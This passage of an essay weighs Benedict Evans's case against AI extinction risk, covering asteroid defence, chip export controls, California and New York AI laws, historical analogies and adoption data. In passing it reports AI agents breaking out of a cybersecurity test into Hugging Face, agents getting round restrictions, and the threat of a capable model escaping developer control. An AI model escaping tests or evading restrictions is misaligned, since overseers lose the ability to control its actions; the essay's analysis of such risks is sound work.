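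*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that we needn't worry about Pascalian reasoning when a risk is above one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the failure almost never causes a fatal crash, yet pilots rehearse it in simulators and nobody thinks they are being fooled. But airlines can estimate that risk from long records of engine failures, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Chappell proposes in a comment on the post that a probability is Pascalian when it is both tiny and poorly supported. By that test, a 1% risk from AI isn't Pascalian, however rough the estimate, but a one-in-a-billion risk might be. Evans's allusion to Pascal therefore supports his argument only if we already know the risk is tiny.

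### Looking for meteorites

Evans says we know that meteorites could destroy mankind, and yet "we're not really looking for them". That is wrong about the ones big enough to do so. NASA met its first target, set in 1998, of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Evans has more of a point about smaller asteroids. A 2005 law gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which is about the size that can level a city. After 20 years it had found only 44% of them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that reaching 90% would take another 30 years at the current rate.

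The astronomer Amy Mainzer (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* that existing telescopes are not sensitive enough to spot these asteroids while they are faint and far away. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that should be sensitive enough. The agency's inspector general (NASA OIG, 2025) reported in *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* that funding constraints pushed the projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA (2026) was still assembling the spacecraft in October 2026.

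The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, 2,698 of them discovered this year. In 2022 NASA practised deflecting an asteroid by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which shortened the small asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. A European probe arrived in November to inspect the damage and found a crater the size of a stadium.

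*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Governments pay to search for asteroids anyway, so they evidently don't need a high probability to fund a search. But they can estimate the risk from craters and orbits, evidence that AI researchers lack, and looking for asteroids deprives nobody of a useful technology. The closest equivalent in AI is testing and monitoring models, and Evans's argument about benefits hardly applies to that.

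### Whether anyone can ban mathematics

Evans argues on practical grounds that trying to control AI is futile. The research is public, and there are more and more open models, which anyone can download and run. When he wrote, LLMs still needed a lot of expensive chips, but he expected models to be more efficient and chips to be everywhere within a decade. He asks readers who insist on comparing AI with nuclear fission to imagine a bomb that anyone could build in a garage from household materials.

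He had used the line about mathematics before. In *When tech says 'no'*, from August 2023, Evans distinguishes between rules that an industry dislikes, rules that would do real damage, and rules that it cannot obey. His example of an impossible rule is a demand for encryption that only our own spies can break. Engineers can't supply it, because "mathematics doesn't work like that". But a company can obey a limit on the size of the models it trains by not training larger ones, though the limit might be foolish or foreign companies might ignore it.

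The real atomic bomb is the better comparison. Its basic physics has been public for decades, but the hard part is getting enriched uranium. For the most powerful AI, the hard part is getting chips. The largest training runs use many thousands of advanced chips, in data centres that are difficult to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

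The United States has used this bottleneck against China since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips. China is short of these chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese laboratories had partly got round the controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a new American rule now requires licences for much of this use. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

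Some of the record supports Evans. The best open models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones, and the controls have held back China's hardware much more than its models. The most advanced models may always be expensive, but the cost of matching last year's keeps falling, so if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, many people will eventually be able to afford it. Evans may well be right that "on a scale of decades, it will happen anyway".

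Futility is an argument against a permanent ban, though, and most proposals are for something less. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause. A delay of five or ten years would help a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control these systems, even if everyone eventually had the technology. Governments can also let development continue under conditions, such as a rule that companies test their models, and futility is a much weaker objection to that than to a worldwide ban.

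### Spreadsheets, cars and the largest developers

In his Contagious interview, Evans makes a separate objection to regulation, that passing a law on AI is like passing a law on spreadsheets. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, kept its muddled accounts in a spreadsheet, and nobody blamed Microsoft. His March 2024 essay *The problem of AI ethics* develops the point with the British Post Office scandal. Faulty accounting software made it look as if money was missing from local branches, courts convicted close to a thousand people, and at least four killed themselves. Nobody concluded that Britain needed a database regulator, a kind of response Evans calls "the wrong level of abstraction".

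He prefers to compare AI with cars. No single law covers collision standards, drunk teenagers, congestion charges and the way General Motors treats its dealers, because these are different problems that different people understand. General Motors can fit seatbelts but can't make anyone wear them. AI also raises different questions in parole hearings, mortgages and drug discovery. He adds that writing laws for AI now is like writing them for cars and aeroplanes in 1910, when most of what anyone said would soon be out of date.

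He is largely right about those uses of AI, which are the essay's subject. He doesn't apply the comparison to extinction, where it works less well. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon or can escape its developer's control, the problem is in the model before any bank or court buys it, and the developer is best placed to find it. Car regulation also includes rules for manufacturers, who must meet collision standards whatever cities decide about congestion.

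California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to a collision standard than to a law on spreadsheets. Its main duties apply to companies that train the models requiring the most computation and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including a model evading its developer's control. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

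Neither law bans anything or tells a bank how to use AI. They even address what Evans thinks went wrong at the Post Office. He blames the refusal to admit the bugs more than the bugs themselves, and says some people at the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, knew about them. Duties to report failures and protection for staff who speak up are sensible remedies for that. These measures are weaker against a danger the developer hasn't noticed. Each company also writes its own safety framework, so a careless one can publish a poor plan and follow it.

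## Whether AI will follow earlier technologies and earlier panics

Evans's belief that life will go on comes mostly from history. In his 2024 essay he writes that people have grown excited about thinking machines every few decades since 1946, and that each wave ended in disappointment. What had looked like progress toward general intelligence was "just more software (or just didn't work)". He expects the same of LLMs. Other critics of the extinction warnings use history differently, arguing that people panic about every new technology and then get over it. Evans has made a similar argument about a different fear.

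### How AI became software

Evans's best-known example is a forecast from 1970, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". His other examples are technologies that worked. In the 1970s and early 1980s, he told Contagious, people thought of databases as a kind of artificial intelligence, and the film *Tron* is about one. People who file expenses today don't think they are asking an AI for money. Phones can now find a book in the background of a fifteen-year-old photograph, an ordinary feature that would have been science fiction ten years earlier.

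In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) uses one slide to show how new technologies come to be seen as software. The slide labels databases "super-human memory" in 1975 and software in 2025, machine learning AI in 2015 and software in 2025, and LLMs AI in 2025 and, with a question mark, software in 2035. The presentation opens with computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is whatever machines can't do yet.

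Minsky's quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine, and he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. According to Tesler, he actually said that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. He was describing people who think intelligence is uniquely human and so won't use the word for anything a machine can do.

Tesler's version is less useful to Evans because it concerns how people use the word "AI". Databases did not lose their superhuman memory when people stopped calling them AI. Evans may be right that in ten years everyone will call LLMs software, but we could infer little from that about what they could do. Getting used to a machine does not make it weaker either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 480* that people are quickly ceasing to be surprised when a computer discovers something new. His example is an AI startup that had just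 proved a quantum conjecture.

The waves that failed are better evidence for Evans, because researchers believed they were close to general intelligence and were wrong about the machines themselves.

### Whether the record supports more than hesitation

Evans says one of the most basic fallacies in predicting technology is to argue that because people were wrong about one thing in the past, they must be wrong about another now. He writes that AI scientists' past errors do not show that they are wrong this time, but that this record "does tell us to hesitate". Yet the essay ends by predicting that AI will follow "all the other waves", and its only support for that prediction is the record of those waves.

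Evans could reply that he says "by default". A default is what we expect when we have nothing better to go on, and it can be reasonable without being certain. But he never says how strong this default is.

A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that this wave of AI will produce AGI. If something has failed to happen on each of *n* occasions, and we began with no idea how often it happens, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). "Every few decades since 1946" suggests three or four earlier waves, none of which produced AGI, so the chance for this wave is one in five or one in six. Laplace's rule assumes that the waves are alike and that every underlying frequency was equally likely at the start. Someone who began by thinking AGI very improbable would get a much lower answer, almost entirely because of that starting belief.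 The estimate also covers only AGI, and extinction would require several more things to go wrong.

Three or four failures therefore justify little more than hesitation. They are compatible with a default that holds 95% of the time, and the remaining 5% matches the probability that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or something as bad. Evans's joke to Contagious, which made an exception for an AGI that "kills us all", states his forecast more accurately than the essay's last paragraph does. But the joke doesn't settle the argument, because the argument is about that exception.

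### Coffee, tobacco and the atom

In a 2024 post for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a cruder argument that he kept meeting, which is that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compares this to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Coffee is also a poor example, because kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

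Alexander then tries to rescue the argument by suggesting that the coffee story may be meant to remind us of many false alarms, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until these had hurt many people. To conclude that a fear is probably a panic because it resembles past panics, we would need to know that false alarms are more common than neglected warnings. He doubts that anyone has shown this or could. He adds that we learn almost nothing from an example if the person offering it went looking for one that fitted.

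Evans does better than the coffee argument on that last point, because his list of earlier AI waves is close to complete. He still has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and the answer depends largely on that choice. If AI belongs with earlier AI, it will probably stall or turn into ordinary software. If it belongs with PCs, the web and smartphones, it will ruin some companies and enrich others, and extinction will not be a concern. If it belongs with leaded petrol, we should listen to the warnings before the harm is obvious.

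A comparison with nuclear physics leads to yet another answer. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Past experience supported Rutherford, since nobody had ever got useful energy out of an atom. The Wodehouse novel that Evans quotes for its comic worry about splitting the atom appeared in 1934, eleven years before Hiroshima. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the Rutherford story to warn against confidence that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander liked the story but admits that it has the same weakness as the one about coffee, because one expert's mistake does not show that other experts are mistaken.

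Failed prophecies of the end of the world have a further weakness as evidence against AI risk. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls a sermon of 1014 in which the Archbishop of York told the English, then losing to the Vikings, that the world was nearing its end. The world didn't end, but two years later a Danish king ruled England, so the alarm had some basis. Nobody could look back on a correct prophecy of human extinction, so every such prophecy on record has failed, and would have failed however large the risk had been.

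A sensible way to choose between reference classes is to ask what caused the outcome in the earlier cases. Companies took years to reorganise around PCs and the web because people had to learn new habits and managers had to change how work was done. AI faces the same obstacles, so platform shifts are a good guide to what it will do to a business. But people stayed in control of spreadsheets because spreadsheets do not pursue anything. That history is little help in predicting whether people will stay in control of AI agents, which do pursue things, at least in the limited sense that they work towards a goal and sometimes get round restrictions on the way.

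Evans partly answers this with a slide in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) that reads, "This is totally different" and then "just like the last time". He is right that every new technology has had some feature nobody had seen before, and that young people in particular were sure it changed everything. But a new feature matters only if it affects the outcome in question, and whether a machine acts on its own makes a large difference to whether people can lose control of it.

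### "Only the biggest thing since the iPhone"

Evans's view has changed less since 2024 than AI has. In the Farnam Street interview he said that AI is "only the biggest thing since the iPhone", and contrasted this with comparisons to computing, electricity or the industrial revolution. He said new companies will be built around it for ten or fifteen years, and then something else will come along.

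His slides are more cautious. In the May 2025 presentation, he admits that if models keep improving with scale, "the change could be a lot bigger" than a platform shift. He proposes that every question about AI has one of two answers, "It will work like every other platform shift" or "No-one knows". A year later the first answer had become a question, "What happened the last time that everything changed?", and the closing advice was to "Presume radical uncertainty". AGI, which had its own chapter in December 2023, does not appear in any of the headings.

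Most of his recent evidence concerns how people use AI. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, from May 2025, Evans observed that most people who used chatbots did so only every week or two, and asked whether this was "a time problem or a product problem". According to his May 2026 slides, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 5% pay. At least 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, and Evans therefore calls consumer use "a mile wide and an inch deep". That figure is slightly less damning than he suggests, because a person who asked two questions every day would send only 730 messages a year, but his general point is fair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as writing in 2026 that if people can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, "it hasn't changed their life".

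Companies are slow to change for other reasons. Evans (2026) argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that even when code is cheap, the hard part is still noticing that a task needs a tool and knowing what the tool should do. An employee may have a better way to handle invoices, but the change could affect 500 people in five departments and require an 18-month sales process.

Surveys of companies mostly support his view. In a March 2025 Morgan Stanley survey, which Evans cited in his slides that May, a quarter of chief information officers already had an LLM project in use, but 40% planned none until at least 2026. By the end of 2025, AI use at work was growing rapidly, though Evans still saw a gap between having used it in the past week and needing it every day. Slow results are normal for an important technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible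 everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived in the following decade.

Some evidence of faster adoption also fits Evans's account. Battelle reported in *The Web As Platform* in September 2026 that more than a billion people had begun using Google's AI Mode within four months of its joining ordinary search. They did not have to seek it out, and Evans has long said that established companies respond to a new technology by making it a feature of what they already sell.

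Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other AI proofs soon followed, some from Google.

Minsky's forecast was too early, but forecasters also underestimate the speed of progress. One told Epoch AI that they had expected gold-medal mathematics to take about twice as long as it did. If past errors are a reason to hesitate, they are a reason to hesitate over predictions of slow progress too. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, so the proofs do not show that AGI is near.

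### Which of these matters for extinction

A model could be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis even if an office uses it once a week to tidy up emails. OpenAI calls this difference the "capability gap", a term Evans thinks is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet suit most people. He may well be right from an investor's point of view.

For extinction risk, ability matters much more than adoption. The argument is that a capable enough machine with the wrong goals could escape control, however few people use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which did not depend on customers adopting them. Average use is also a poor guide to how much the people building AI use it. Evans's own slides show that companies spend far more on AI for coding than for anything else, and the programmers who use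 it all day include those who build the next models.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that often go together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades. Evans's evidence that companies are slow to adopt technology bears on the last claim but has little bearing on the other two, which concern a few laboratories that adopt AI faster than anyone else.

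Adoption does matter in some versions of the danger. People might gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, and slow adoption would reduce that risk. Weak demand could also leave the laboratories without enough money for larger models. There is little sign of that so far, since the four biggest American spenders planned about $700 billion of capital investment for 2026.

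### The charge of moral panic

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Evans used the phrase in the January 2024 interview, when Contagious asked what fake images and videos would do to that year's elections. "All the moral panic entrepreneurs", he said, had moved on from Facebook destroying democracy to AI destroying democracy, and in a couple of years they would move on again. He was not talking about extinction. The phrase does not appear in his 2024 essay or in the presentations of May 2025 and May 2026, and no wider use by him has surfaced. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Evans's old firm, did apply it to fears of killer AI, in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.

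Evans overstates his case even about democracy. He calls the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, "basically a hoax". Critics exaggerated when they claimed, without good evidence, that the firm had used Facebook data to swing elections, but it did obtain the data of tens of millions of users without their consent.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the damage and turned the young people into "folk devils", symbols of what was wrong with society. In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a group held responsible, consensus that the threat is real, disproportion and volatility.

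Fears of extinction from AI plainly meet Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of concern for a moral panic. The hostility criterion fits less well, because the obvious folk devils are the AI companies, and several of their leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement. Consensus is weak outside a small circle. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book talk why protesters against data centres had so little to do with people campaigning about AI extinction risk, and the audience laughed. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for a panic within one section of society, and AI safety researchers might count as such a section.

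Public attention to AI risk has been volatile, with bursts in the spring of 2023 and September 2026. During the second, Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI was rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". The underlying worry has been much steadier. Researchers were publishing on it two decades ago, when few people paid attention.

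The remaining criterion is disproportion, and calling something a "panic" without it is only an insult. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest several signs of disproportion, such as invented figures or a surge of attention when the danger has not grown. These signs work well for street crime, where headlines can be compared with statistics, but badly for AI. The September alarm followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of a test, so both attention and evidence had increased.

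People raising the alarm have estimated the risk. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20%, according to the writer Andrew Doyle. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10% within a decade, as Wennerberg reports. If either estimate is about right, the public is much too calm, but if the true figure is one in a billion, the alarm is absurd. Evans says that nobody knows the figure. If so, nobody can say whether the fear of extinction is proportionate. A critic can still show that a particular story exaggerates a particular incident, because that requires only the facts of the incident.
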